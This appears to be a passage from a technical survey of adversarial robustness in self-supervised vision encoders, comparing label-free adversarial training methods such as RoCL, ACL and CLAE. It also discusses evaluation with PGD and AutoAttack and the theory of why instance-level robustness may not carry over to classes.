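The two images cannot overlap if their displacements add up to less than the distance between them. The margin inequality requires the same condition for images of different classes. The adversarial margin (unrelated to a classifier's margin) measures how far a pair is from overlapping, and a negative value means the pair overlaps. If the clean features of *a* and *b* are 1.0 apart, the attacked *b* comes within 0.7 of *a*, and the attacked *a* has moved 0.2, the adversarial margin is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, or 50% of the original distance.

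Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied these measures to six self-supervised encoders and a supervised one, all based on ResNet-50 and trained without adversarial training. The encoders ranked differently depending on the measure. AMDIM, for example, had the lowest overlap risk (34.3%) but the highest breakaway risk (0.414%), more than ten times that of SimCLR. Some differences between encoders appeared only under weak attacks. After five untargeted steps, the median universal quantile was 14% for PixPro and 81% for AMDIM. After 50 steps it was 99.9% for every encoder, meaning that the attack had moved a typical image's representation farther than the distance between the representations of almost any two different photographs.

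They then trained one encoder, MoCo v2, for ten more epochs with attacked images added. MoCo v2 is a contrastive method like SimCLR, but it takes its negatives from a queue of features that a slowly changing copy of the encoder computed for earlier batches. This produced three new versions, each trained with a different attack. The label-free measures below use perturbations of at most 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. Clean accuracy is measured with a standard linear probe on ImageNet.

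| Measure | Ordinary MoCo v2 | Trained on targeted attacks | Trained on untargeted attacks | Trained on attacks on the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal quantile, 50 steps (lower is better) | 99.9% | 75.4% | 30.4% | 3.4% |
| Relative quantile, 50 steps (higher is better) | 20.5% | 62.8% | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
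| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean accuracy | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
| Successful impersonations, 3 steps | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Successful impersonations, 50 steps | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

The ordinary encoder's breakaway risk looks low given that its nearest-neighbour accuracy is zero. Both results can occur if the attack pushes an image's features away from the whole collection. Most other images are then farther from the attacked features than the original is, but a few are closer, which is enough to make the nearest neighbour wrong.

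Every label-free measure improved greatly, but clean accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points. The last two rows are less encouraging, and show how often a linear probe that the attacker did not use classified a cat as a dog or a dog as a cat. Adversarial training halved the success rate of three-step attacks but hardly changed that of 50-step attacks. Petrov and Kwiatkowska add that the successful images now contained visible distortions, some resembling features of the other animal. A person checking the images could notice these distortions, which provides some protection.

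Part of the contrast comes from the strength of the attacks. The label-free measures used steps of 0.001, so 50 steps can move a pixel value by only 0.05 in a box 0.1 wide, and the estimate of overlap risk used only ten steps. An overlap risk of 0.0% is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attack with more steps. Doubling the budget to 0.10 also made the targeted attack on ordinary MoCo v2 slightly less effective, with 21.9% of the distance remaining instead of 20.5%. Short steps in a larger box are a likelier cause of this than gradient masking, although Athalye and colleagues list such a result as a sign of masking.

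Petrov and Kwiatkowska call label-free robustness a stronger requirement than robust classification. It is stronger in one respect, because these measures penalize an encoder for confusing two photographs of the same dog, which wouldn't be an error for a dog classifier. But an attacked image can remain closest to its own original and still cross a class boundary if the original was close to that boundary, so good scores don't guarantee robust classification.

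Because gradient attacks can fail, they also computed certified accuracy by randomised smoothing, using a linear probe trained on noisy images. At a Euclidean radius of 0.935, the adversarially trained encoders had about three times the certified accuracy of ordinary MoCo v2. This is firmer evidence of an improvement, but against much smaller changes to the image. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, is about 0.6/255 per value. The test covered only 200 images.

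The same recipe helped much less with MoCo v3, a later version of the method with a transformer encoder. Overlap risk, one of the label-free measures, fell from 62.8% to between 4.4% and 9.6%, but the encoder became easier to exploit. Breakaway risk rose, and 50-step impersonations succeeded about 95% of the time, up from 90%. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suspect that the learning rate was too low.

### Self-supervised encoders without adversarial training

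Label-free adversarial training would be less necessary if learning without labels produced robust features by itself. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders with a supervised one, all without adversarial training. On ImageNet, they tested linear classifiers on the frozen encoders under 34 attack settings. Eighteen of these compute a separate perturbation for each image, and the other sixteen add one universal perturbation to every image.

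The table gives accuracy on clean images, the average over all 34 settings, and the results of 40-step PGD at two budgets. The supplement to *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* lists these budgets as 0.25 and 1 without a unit. They are presumably multiples of 1/255, since no ordinary network would keep 40% accuracy under a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

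| Encoder | Clean | Average of 34 settings | PGD, budget 0.25 | PGD, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 42.6% | 0.8% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 0.5% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 42.6% | 1.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 42.6% | 1.2% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 35.4% | 0.3% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
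| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 26.8% | 0.2% |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust than the supervised one on ImageNet, but their averages support this for four of the seven self-supervised encoders. The averages also combine very different attacks. An attack that changes a single pixel left between 66% and 74% of answers correct, while one that searches for the smallest successful change left none correct. If an encoder had to classify an image correctly under every attack, as in AutoAttack, all eight encoders would score close to zero at a budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget.

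One-step attacks were misleading here too. On CIFAR-10, raising FGSM's budget from 0.25 to 1 increased the accuracy of all seven self-supervised encoders, and Barlow Twins rose from 33% to 54%. Under PGD with the larger budget, no encoder's accuracy exceeded 0.03%.

The type of loss does not explain the ranking. MoCo v3 and SimCLR both use InfoNCE but rank at opposite ends of the table. Within the MoCo family, the average rose from 17.4% in version 1 to 32.4% in version 2 and 40.5% in version 3. Çağatan and colleagues credit the projection head added in version 2 and the prediction head and larger batches of version 3. They also suggest that the slowly updated copy of the encoder helps, but version 1 has one too and did worst of the three. Clean accuracy also rose, from 60.6% to 74.6%, and the published models differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference made the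 later versions more robust.

Replacing the ResNet with a vision transformer of similar size raised DINO's average from 34.2% to 41.7% but lowered MoCo v3's from 40.5% to 28.5%.

To find out whether the weakness came from the encoder or the classifier, they divided the distance a weak FGSM attack moved the class scores by the distance it moved the features. This ratio plays much the same role as the norm of the weight difference in the margin inequality. On ImageNet it was 3.0 for the supervised encoder, 9.4 for Barlow Twins and 17.4 for SwAV. Barlow Twins nevertheless kept more accuracy than the supervised encoder under this attack, 42.4% against 38.8%. A large ratio may only mean that an encoder's features are small and its classifier's weights correspondingly large.

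On nine other classification datasets, again with frozen encoders, all seven self-supervised encoders had higher average accuracy under attack than the supervised one (32.4% to 40.3%, against 31.2%). Six of them were also more accurate on clean images. The advantage was less consistent on other tasks. When the encoders were used to outline objects in Pascal VOC photographs, attacks lowered the standard overlap score of all eight encoders from 74–78 to 16–21. In detecting people, the supervised encoder's average score under attack was 18.0, near the middle of a range from 13.1 to 22.0.

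Çağatan and colleagues also fine-tuned whole networks on clean images from the nine classification datasets. For perturbations computed per image, they compared the percentage of accuracy lost on ImageNet with the percentage lost on the new datasets. The rank correlation between the two was 0.79 with frozen encoders and 0.12 after fine-tuning. These figures are rough because there were only eight encoders, and the second is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. For universal perturbations the correlation stayed high, at 0.88.

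On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with labels can greatly change an encoder's accuracy under attack, even without adversarial examples. Under the weak FGSM attack, SwAV had the lowest accuracy of the eight encoders when they were frozen (19.4%) and the highest after fine-tuning (79.9%). The supervised encoder went from the highest (42.8%) to the lowest (62.3%).

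## Attacking an image's identity instead of its class

SimCLR's InfoNCE loss is cross-entropy for the task of matching a view to its partner, so the image's identity already takes the place of the class. PGD needs nothing from a loss except its gradient with respect to the pixels. Adversarial training can therefore keep the min-max problem and put the contrastive loss ℓ where cross-entropy stood:

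$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\max_{\delta \in S}\; \ell\big(t(x)+\delta,\; t'(x),\; N\big)\Big]$$

Here *t*(*x*) and *t′*(*x*) are two random views of the image *x*, and *N* is the set of views of other images in the batch. Kim and colleagues call the inner part an instance-wise attack, because it makes the network confuse one image, or instance, with another.

### PGD on one view

The attack changes the first view and leaves its partner and the negatives alone. With *v* for the view under attack, which starts at *t*(*x*), each step is

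$$v^{k+1} = \Pi\left(v^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{v}\, \ell(v^{k},\, t'(x),\, N)\right)\right)$$

The projection keeps *v* within the budget of *t*(*x*), which is the image after cropping and recolouring, not the original photograph.

Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and the batch contains three candidates: the partner, with similarity 0.9 to the view, and two negatives, with similarities 0.2 and 0.1. The exponentials are 6.05, 1.49 and 1.22, so the partner's probability is 6.05/8.76. Now suppose PGD finds a perturbation that lowers the similarity to the partner to 0.3 and raises the similarity to the first negative to 0.7.

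| | Similarity to partner | Similarities to negatives | Partner's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.9 | 0.2, 0.1 | 69% | 0.37 |
| After the attack | 0.3 | 0.7, 0.1 | 26% | 1.36 |

After the attack, the network gives the first negative a probability of 57% and so matches the view to the wrong image.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the partner's similarity is −(1 − *p*)/τ, where *p* is the partner's probability. With respect to each negative's similarity, it is that negative's probability divided by τ. Before the attack, these derivatives are −0.62 for the partner and 0.34 and 0.28 for the negatives. After it, they are −1.49, 1.14 and 0.34. PGD can therefore raise the loss by moving the view away from its partner or toward other images, and as the attack proceeds, the gradient gives more weight to the negative that the view already resembles most.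 The gradient is nonzero even at the clean image because the partner is a different view, whereas the consistency losses described earlier have zero gradient there.

The negatives also penalize a constant encoder, but the penalty is limited. An encoder that gives every view the same features has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, in this example, which is worse than 0.37 but better than 1.36. As with the consistency term in TRADES, collapsing to a constant solution lowers the loss if training cannot otherwise bring the attacked loss below that of the constant solution.

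### RoCL

Kim and colleagues built their method, robust contrastive learning (RoCL), on this attack. For every image, PGD takes seven steps of 0.007 within a budget of 8/255. The attacked view then joins the partner as a second positive. With *v* for the clean view, *v′* for its partner and *v*ᵃ for the attacked copy of *v*, and *s* for the cosine similarity of their outputs, the main loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RoCL}} = -\log\frac{e^{s(v,v')/\tau}+e^{s(v,v^{a})/\tau}}{e^{s(v,v')/\tau}+e^{s(v,v^{a})/\tau}+\sum_{n\in N}e^{s(v,n)/\tau}}$$

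A second term, weighted by λ = 1/256, is the ordinary contrastive loss with the attacked view as the anchor and *v′* as its partner.

Because the numerator adds the two positives, one close positive is enough to keep the main loss low. With the pre-attack similarities from the example, adding an attacked copy whose similarity to the clean view is 0.3 lowers the loss from 0.37 to 0.30, even though the attack has succeeded. The pull on the clean partner (0.39) is also more than three times the pull on the attacked copy (0.12). So the loss that RoCL minimises is milder than the min-max objective, which would count only the attacked view. However, in runs of 500 epochs, raising the second term's weight λ from 1/256 to 1/16 reduced accuracy under attack from 38.1% to 35.1%.

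The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Kim and colleagues trained RoCL for 1,000 epochs, which took about 42 hours on two graphics cards, and tested everything with 20 steps of white-box PGD.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL, standard linear probe | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |
| RoCL, adversarial linear probe | 80.43% | 47.69% | 15.53% |
| Supervised PGD training | 81.63% | 44.50% | 14.47% |
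| TRADES | 77.03% | 48.01% | 22.55% |

An ordinary SimCLR encoder had only 0.63% robust accuracy in the same test at 8/255, so the instance-wise attack made a large difference. The adversarial probe raised RoCL's robust accuracy by 7.4 points, putting it ahead of supervised PGD training. This gain suggests that the standard probe had given too little weight to stable features in the encoder. On a ResNet-50, the adversarial probe raised robust accuracy by less, from 43.56% to 45.33%, which was still below the 46.76% from supervised PGD training. On CIFAR-100, RoCL with a standard probe reached 19.31%, compared with 20.09% for supervised training.

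RoCL did especially well against types of perturbation that neither method had used in training. When the attacker could change an image by a total of 12 (l1 norm), RoCL kept 76.17% accuracy and the supervised network 55.74%. Under l2 attacks, the supervised network led by 72.26% to 66.39% at a budget of 0.25, but RoCL led by 63.82% to 59.26% at 0.5. Doubling the budget therefore lowered the supervised network's accuracy by 13 points and RoCL's by less than 3. RoCL may resist l2 perturbations unusually well, but an attack that gains so little from a larger budget may simply be failing to find the errors.

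Kim and colleagues also used RoCL to attack other networks. Instance-wise examples, made without labels on RoCL's encoder, cut the supervised network's accuracy to 47.25%, nearly as low as white-box PGD did. PGD examples made with labels on the same encoder and a linear classifier left it at 69.83%. The perturbation may not have caused the errors on the instance-wise examples, because doubling its budget to 16/255 left accuracy at 47.42%. Those examples may also have been cropped and recoloured, as they are in training, and the supervised network may have failed on the distorted pictures with or without a perturbation.

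### Does the attack need the negatives?

A simpler attack would push the view's output away from where it started, without using the other images. Kim and colleagues tried three such losses for the attack and kept the contrastive loss for training.

| Loss that the attack raises | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |
| Mean squared error | 88.35% | 40.12% | 7.88% |
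| Manhattan distance | 84.40% | 21.05% | 1.65% |
| Cosine similarity | 73.49% | 9.30% | 0.06% |

They conclude that the contrastive loss is the most effective. But at the usual budget it beats mean squared error by only 0.15 points, while mean squared error gives 4.6 points more clean accuracy. A reader who cares about both robustness and clean accuracy would probably choose mean squared error. With that loss, the attack doesn't need negatives, although the training loss still needs them to keep the images apart.

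The poor result with cosine similarity is harder to interpret. If the output vectors had length 1, the squared distance between two of them would be 2 minus twice their cosine, and both losses would move PGD in the same direction at every step. The 31-point gap must therefore come from the vectors' lengths, which the cosine ignores, or from some other difference between the runs. The table includes only one run for each loss, so it supports the claim that the choice of loss matters better than it supports any explanation of the effect.

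Larger batches, which supply more negatives, did not steadily improve robust accuracy either. In the shorter runs, it was about 37% with 256 images per batch, 38.05% with 512 and 34.98% with 1,024.

### RoCL under AutoAttack

Kim and colleagues checked that their attack had converged. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered RoCL's accuracy only from 40.27% to 39.74%. Later measurements with AutoAttack were much lower. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports 26.12% for RoCL with a standard linear probe, 14 points below the original 40.27%.

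Besides the stronger attack, their measurement had a weaker encoder or classifier from the start, with a clean accuracy of 77.90%, almost 6 points below what Kim and colleagues had reported. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran both attacks in one evaluation in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, which helps separate the two effects. All results in the table are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a standard linear probe, and the supervised rows are networks trained on labelled adversarial examples.

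| Model and source | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL, Kim and colleagues | 83.71% | 40.27% | |
| RoCL, Fan and colleagues | 79.90% | 39.54% | 28.38% |
| RoCL, Luo and colleagues | 77.90% | | 26.12% |
| Supervised, Fan and colleagues | 79.77% | 44.40% | 42.22% |
| Supervised, Luo and colleagues | 84.35% | | 46.23% |

In the evaluation by Fan and colleagues, changing only the attack lowered RoCL's accuracy by 11.2 points, but the supervised network's by only 2.2. The attack therefore probably explains most of the drop from 40% to 26%, and differences in training explain the rest.

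RoCL was about 4 or 5 points behind the supervised network under PGD, but under AutoAttack it was 14 points behind in one paper and 20 in the other. Extra PGD steps had made almost no difference, so the larger gap seems to come from the kind of attack rather than its length. At least one of AutoAttack's four attacks must find errors on RoCL that plain PGD misses.

Luo and colleagues measured 29.69% accuracy for RoCL under AutoAttack and 47.00% for their supervised network, both using the adversarial probe. The finding that RoCL could beat supervised training therefore depended on testing with PGD.

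### Where to put the attack

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, started from the same idea in the same year but had a different use in mind. They wanted good starting weights for supervised adversarial training. Their method, adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), comes in three variants, which differ in the views that the attack changes:

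- **Adversarial to adversarial.** PGD attacks both views of an image, and the loss compares the two attacked views.
- **Adversarial to standard.** PGD attacks one view, and the loss compares it with a clean partner.
- **Dual stream.** The loss compares two clean views with each other, and separately compares the two attacked copies of those views with each other.

The dual-stream version proceeds as follows for each batch.

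1. Make two random views of every image.
2. Attack both views at once with five steps of PGD, choosing the two perturbations together so that they raise the contrastive loss between the attacked views.
3. Compute the contrastive loss on the clean views.
4. Compute the contrastive loss on the attacked views.
5. Add the two losses with equal weight and update the network.

To compare the variants, Jiang and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 with each one for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 without labels. They then fine-tuned the whole network with TRADES, using all the labels. The last column gives accuracy under PGD.

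| Pretraining | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| SimCLR, no attack | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| Adversarial to adversarial | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| Adversarial to standard | 80.82% | 52.11% |
| Dual stream | 82.19% | 52.82% |

Attacking both views, with no clean view in the loss, worked poorly. It improved robustness by only 0.15 points over SimCLR, and clean accuracy was lower than without any pretraining. Jiang and colleagues think that requiring two worst-case views to agree is too strict and damages the features. Both versions that kept a clean view in the loss brought larger gains.

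Fan and colleagues ran a similar comparison while developing their own method, AdvCL, and tested frozen encoders with a standard probe. Attacking both views instead of one reduced clean accuracy from 77.07% to 73.12% and hardly changed robust accuracy, which went from 42.12% to 42.48%. They got much better results by leaving both random views clean and attacking the original image as a third view, which gave 80.17% clean and 50.19% robust accuracy. They reason that an attacker will alter whole photographs, not small, recoloured crops of them. AdvCL also trains on pseudo-labels from clustering, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for ACL.

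### Separate batch-normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation causes problems for a network trained on both clean and attacked views. For each batch, a batch normalisation layer subtracts each feature's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and rescales the result with two learned numbers. During training it also keeps running averages of the mean and standard deviation, which the finished network uses on new images.

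Suppose a feature has mean 0 on clean views and mean 2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41. After normalisation, the clean views are centred on −0.71 and the attacked views on 0.71, so neither group has the zero mean that normalisation is meant to give the following layers. If the test images are all of one kind, the stored averages are wrong for all of them.

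ACL's solution, which Jiang and colleagues took from earlier work on supervised classifiers, is to give each normalisation layer two sets of statistics and learned parameters, one for clean views and one for attacked views. Both kinds of view use the same convolutional weights. After training, Jiang and colleagues normally keep the set for attacked views.

The effect was larger than the effect of any other choice in their experiments. These are the results after fine-tuning, as before.

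| Normalisation | Adversarial to standard: clean | Adversarial to standard: robust | Dual stream: clean | Dual stream: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set | 75.15% | 35.60% | 73.15% | 40.10% |
| Two sets, keep the clean one | 81.54% | 51.59% | 82.46% | 52.36% |
| Two sets, keep the adversarial one | 80.82% | 52.11% | 82.19% | 52.82% |

With one shared set, pretraining left the fine-tuned networks 9 to 14 points less robust than a network that started from random weights. With two sets, it mattered little which one fine-tuning started from, presumably because fine-tuning on attacked images adapts the statistics anyway.

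With a frozen encoder, robustness depends on which set of statistics is used. Jiang and colleagues trained a standard linear probe on the dual-stream encoder and got 91.02% clean and 0.20% robust accuracy with the clean set, against 79.76% and 30.31% with the adversarial set. Training the probe adversarially raised robust accuracy to 44.22% with the adversarial set and to 0.28% with the clean set. The convolutional weights are identical in all four cases, so they are not robust in themselves. Someone who downloads the encoder and loads the clean statistics will have an accurate network with almost no robustness.

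Later papers report higher robustness for ACL with a standard probe than the original paper did, even though they tested it with stronger attacks. Fan and colleagues measured 42.87% under PGD and 39.13% under AutoAttack, and Luo and colleagues measured 40.44% and 37.62%. Their clean accuracies, 77.88% and 79.32%, are close to the original 79.76%. The extra 10 points or so of robustness may come from how each group trained the linear classifier. Unlike RoCL, ACL lost only 3 or 4 points when AutoAttack replaced PGD, so its measured robustness depends much less on the choice of attack. ACL was still 3 points behind the supervised network in one paper and almost 9 in the other.

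### How much fine-tuning gains from ACL

Compared with random weights, dual-stream pretraining raised robust accuracy after fine-tuning from 49.36% to 52.82%, a gain of 3.5 points. The table of variants includes ordinary SimCLR, which pretrains without attacks, as a control. SimCLR accounts for 0.6 points of the gain in robust accuracy, and the adversarial part accounts for the other 2.9. Clean accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but most of that gain, 1.7 points, came from SimCLR.

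On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 23.07% to 28.33% and clean accuracy from 49.12% to 56.77%. Jiang and colleagues also compared ACL with the best earlier approach of this kind, adversarial pretraining on Selfie, a task in which a network picks the right patch to fill a gap in an image. ACL's robust accuracy was 3.0 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points higher on CIFAR-100. With a wide residual network, the improvement over random weights was smaller, with accuracy rising from 55.46% to 56.72%. Large networks may benefit less from pretraining, although one comparison cannot establish that.

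Fine-tuning from ACL was also fast. The network reached 47.38% accuracy on held-out attacked images after one epoch, while a network starting from random weights took 74 epochs longer to reach that accuracy. This saves computation only for someone who already has the pretrained encoder, because pretraining took 1,000 epochs. Robust overfitting still occurred. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned for longer without lowering the learning rate early, robust accuracy ended 1 point lower.

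AutoAttack confirms that fine-tuned networks profit from ACL but leaves the size of the benefit uncertain.

| Start of adversarial fine-tuning | AutoAttack accuracy, Fan and colleagues | AutoAttack accuracy, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 46.19% | 48.96% |
| RoCL | 47.88% | 45.02% |
| ACL | 49.27% | 49.46% |

The two papers agree closely on ACL but disagree about the supervised baseline, which Luo and colleagues describe as heavily tuned. The difference in baselines is enough to shrink ACL's advantage from 3.1 points to 0.5 and to turn RoCL's advantage into a deficit. Kim and colleagues also found that plain adversarial fine-tuning of a ResNet-18 from RoCL gave 40.77% accuracy under PGD, below the 44.50% from supervised training alone. Accuracy reached 49.66% only when they kept the contrastive loss during fine-tuning.

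Fan and colleagues tested how well encoders trained on CIFAR-10 transfer to STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. With standard linear probes fitted for STL-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.29% for ACL, 22.26% for the supervised encoder and 18.65% for RoCL, so ACL's features transferred better than those learned with labels. When the whole network was adversarially fine-tuned on STL-10, however, starting from the supervised encoder gave slightly higher accuracy, 33.10% against 32.50% for ACL.

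### Training with few labels

The case for label-free pretraining is strongest when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with labels for 10% and 1% of the training images (5,000 and 500). They first pretrained an encoder with ACL on all 50,000 images, then followed the pseudo-label procedure described earlier. They used the encoder to initialize both the ordinary classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels and the final robust network.

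They compared the result with UAT++, which has no pretraining, and with the same procedure using Selfie in place of ACL.

| Method | 10% of labels: clean | 10% of labels: robust | 1% of labels: clean | 1% of labels: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 70.79% | 50.43% | 41.88% | 30.46% |
| With Selfie | 72.16% | 50.37% | 53.54% | 37.75% |
| With ACL | 76.66% | 51.09% | 75.66% | 50.67% |

With 5,000 labels, pretraining mainly improved clean accuracy. Reducing the labels to 500 lowered robust accuracy by 20 points for UAT++ and by less than half a point for ACL. Luo and colleagues later tested the ACL networks with AutoAttack and found the same pattern. Robust accuracy was 45.65% with 1% of the labels and 45.47% with 10%, both close to the 46.23% of their supervised network, which used all the labels.

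The pseudo-labels explain this. With 500 labels, the classifier that started from ACL assigned the right class to 86.73% of the training images, compared with 46.75% with Selfie and 37.67% for UAT++. Uesato and colleagues had found that robust accuracy barely falls until more than about a fifth of the pseudo-labels are wrong. ACL's error rate of 13% is below that threshold, and the other two error rates are far above it.

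This success may come more from contrastive learning than from the attacks. Good pseudo-labels require an encoder that separates the classes on clean images, which an ordinary SimCLR encoder does well. Generating the pseudo-labels with SimCLR would show how much the adversarial part of the pretraining contributes, but Jiang and colleagues compared ACL only with Selfie and UAT++.

### Attacks for better features

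In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) present CLAE, a method that looks much like the other two. They use adversarial examples to create harder pairs because they consider random views often too easy. A network that can already match most pairs learns little from further training. They state that they do not aim to make the encoder resist attacks.

In *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, Qi and Shah (2022) group RoCL, ACL and CLAE because all three compute a new perturbation for each image. They distinguish the three methods by the views that form a pair. RoCL pairs an attacked view with a different view of the same image, ACL can attack both views, and CLAE pairs a view with its own attacked copy.

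CLAE's attack also takes the whole batch into account. In the matching task, the features of the candidates play the role that the class weights play in a linear classifier. The attacked copies in CLAE are the candidates, so each perturbation changes a weight vector and affects the loss of every anchor in the batch. For a batch of *B* images with views *x*₁ to *x*_B, the perturbations together maximise

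$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} -\log\frac{\exp\big(f(x_i+\delta_i)\cdot f(x_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp\big(f(x_k+\delta_k)\cdot f(x_i)/\tau\big)}$$

Perturbing the copy of image 3, for instance, raises the sum by making the copy less like image 3 and more like all the other images. The copy becomes a harder positive for image 3 and a harder negative for the others. RoCL's attack, by contrast, perturbs each view to raise only that view's own loss.

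Ho and Vasconcelos use a single FGSM step from the clean view. At that starting point the view and its copy are identical, so if the feature vectors have length 1, their similarity is at its maximum and has zero gradient. The direction of the step then depends only on the other images. The training loss is the sum of the ordinary contrastive loss and the loss with attacked copies. Like ACL, the method uses separate normalisation statistics for the two.

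They tested CLAE with three contrastive methods, including SimCLR, and judged it by how well simple classifiers performed on the resulting features. They report improvements on several datasets. ACL's results weakly suggest the same benefit, since dual-stream pretraining led to slightly higher clean accuracy after fine-tuning than SimCLR did (82.19% against 81.57%). For robustness, a single step without a random start would be unwise, given how supervised training on FGSM examples failed.

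### A case where the role of labels is unclear

A training method can depend on class labels even if they do not appear in its loss. *C-LEAD* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sur, 2025) trains an encoder with a contrastive loss in which an image's positives are two attacked copies of it, one made by PGD and the other by the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient method. This loss uses no class labels, but both attacks normally work against a classifier's output for a known class, and Ghosh and colleagues do not specify what the attacks maximise here. If they use the true class, labels enter the training through the perturbations. The final step, a linear classifier on the frozen encoder, uses CIFAR-10 labels, as any linear probe does.

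Ghosh and colleagues report a high accuracy of 68.67% under PGD for a ResNet-50 at a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), but there are good reasons to doubt that the network is this robust. Its accuracy was only 55.28% under FGSM, and a one-step attack outperforming an iterative one is the first warning sign listed by Athalye and colleagues. The PGD attack also seems weak, because it left an undefended ResNet-50 with 15.59% accuracy, while the PGD attack of Kim and colleagues left their undefended network with 0.00% at 8/255. Ghosh and colleagues do not report results under AutoAttack.

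Their comparison with other methods has another problem. A row named "ROC1" lists accuracies of 67.59% under FGSM and 66.76% under PGD, but the RoCL paper reports the first number for an l2 attack and the second for examples transferred from another network. RoCL's accuracy under white-box PGD with a ResNet-50 and a standard probe is 43.56%.

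## Why robustness for instances may not carry over to classes

RoCL and ACL train an encoder to match an attacked view to its own image. A classifier has to put the view in the right class, which can fail even when the matching succeeds. Suppose the encoder gives an attacked photograph of a dog a probability of 0.35 of matching its own original, 0.05 of matching one other dog, and 0.06 of matching each of ten cats. The original is still the best match, so the attack has not changed which image the encoder picks. But the probabilities add up to 0.40 for dogs and 0.60 for cats, so a classifier that sums them by class predicts "cat".

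### The argument from overlapping views

Luo and colleagues nevertheless give an argument for expecting robustness to carry over. They take its first two steps from earlier theory of contrastive learning.

1. Strong random transformations make the views of different images in the same class overlap. Small crops of two dog photographs may both show only a patch of brown fur.
2. Training gives all views of an image similar features. If two images share a view, the features of both must lie close to those of the shared view, so chains of overlapping images pull a whole class together.
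3. The boxes around views of different classes do not overlap. The features can then stay constant throughout each box and still differ between classes.

If all three hold, an encoder that keeps an image's identity stable under attack also keeps its class stable.

The second step is weaker when the features are only roughly equal. Suppose the features of all views of an image lie within 0.1 of each other on a sphere of radius 1. The features of two images that share a view then lie within 0.2 of each other. In a chain of twenty images, each sharing a view with the next, the features of the first and last images lie within 2.0 of each other. No two points on the sphere are farther apart than 2.0, so this bound doesn't limit how different those features can be.

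The third step depends on the budget. With a budget of 8/255, an attack can change pixel values of 100 and 110 to 105. If two views from different classes differ by no more than 16/255 in every value, an attack can turn both into the same image, and no classifier can assign that image to both classes.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a formal version of the step from images to classes. They treat an image's identity as a refinement of its class, so each identity belongs to exactly one class, and the probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its identities. A change of crop or colour that leaves the probability of every identity the same therefore leaves the probability of every class the same.

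The result requires exact equality, and it concerns changes in the random transformation, not the attacker's perturbation. It also implies nothing about accuracy, because a constant encoder meets the condition. The refinement fails if, for example, a crop of a bird photograph and a crop of a cat photograph are both plain black, because the same view then has two identities in two classes.

### Strong transformations break the separation

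Such views exist in CIFAR-10, and Luo and colleagues measured how close together the classes come. Supervised adversarial training usually shifts the image by a few pixels and flips it at random. Contrastive methods may crop the image to as little as a tenth of its area, about 10 by 10 pixels, and enlarge the crop to full size. They also distort the colours of 80% of views and turn 20% grey.

For each kind of transformation, they made 50 views of every training image and found the smallest distance between two views from different classes, measured as the largest difference in any pixel value. Earlier work had found that this distance exceeds 16/255 with the mild supervised transformations. With the contrastive ones it is close to zero, because some photographs contain plain black or white areas, and crops of these areas can be identical.

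The transformations that the first step needs therefore violate the third. It is less clear how much this matters, because a single pair of black crops can bring the smallest distance to zero. The measurement shows that no classifier could be right on every attacked training view, but it doesn't show how many views collide.

Luo and colleagues also compared the transformed training images with the unaltered test images across the whole dataset, using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of samples differ. The difference was about six times as large with contrastive transformations as with supervised ones. An encoder may therefore become robust around small, recoloured crops but remain less robust around whole photographs.

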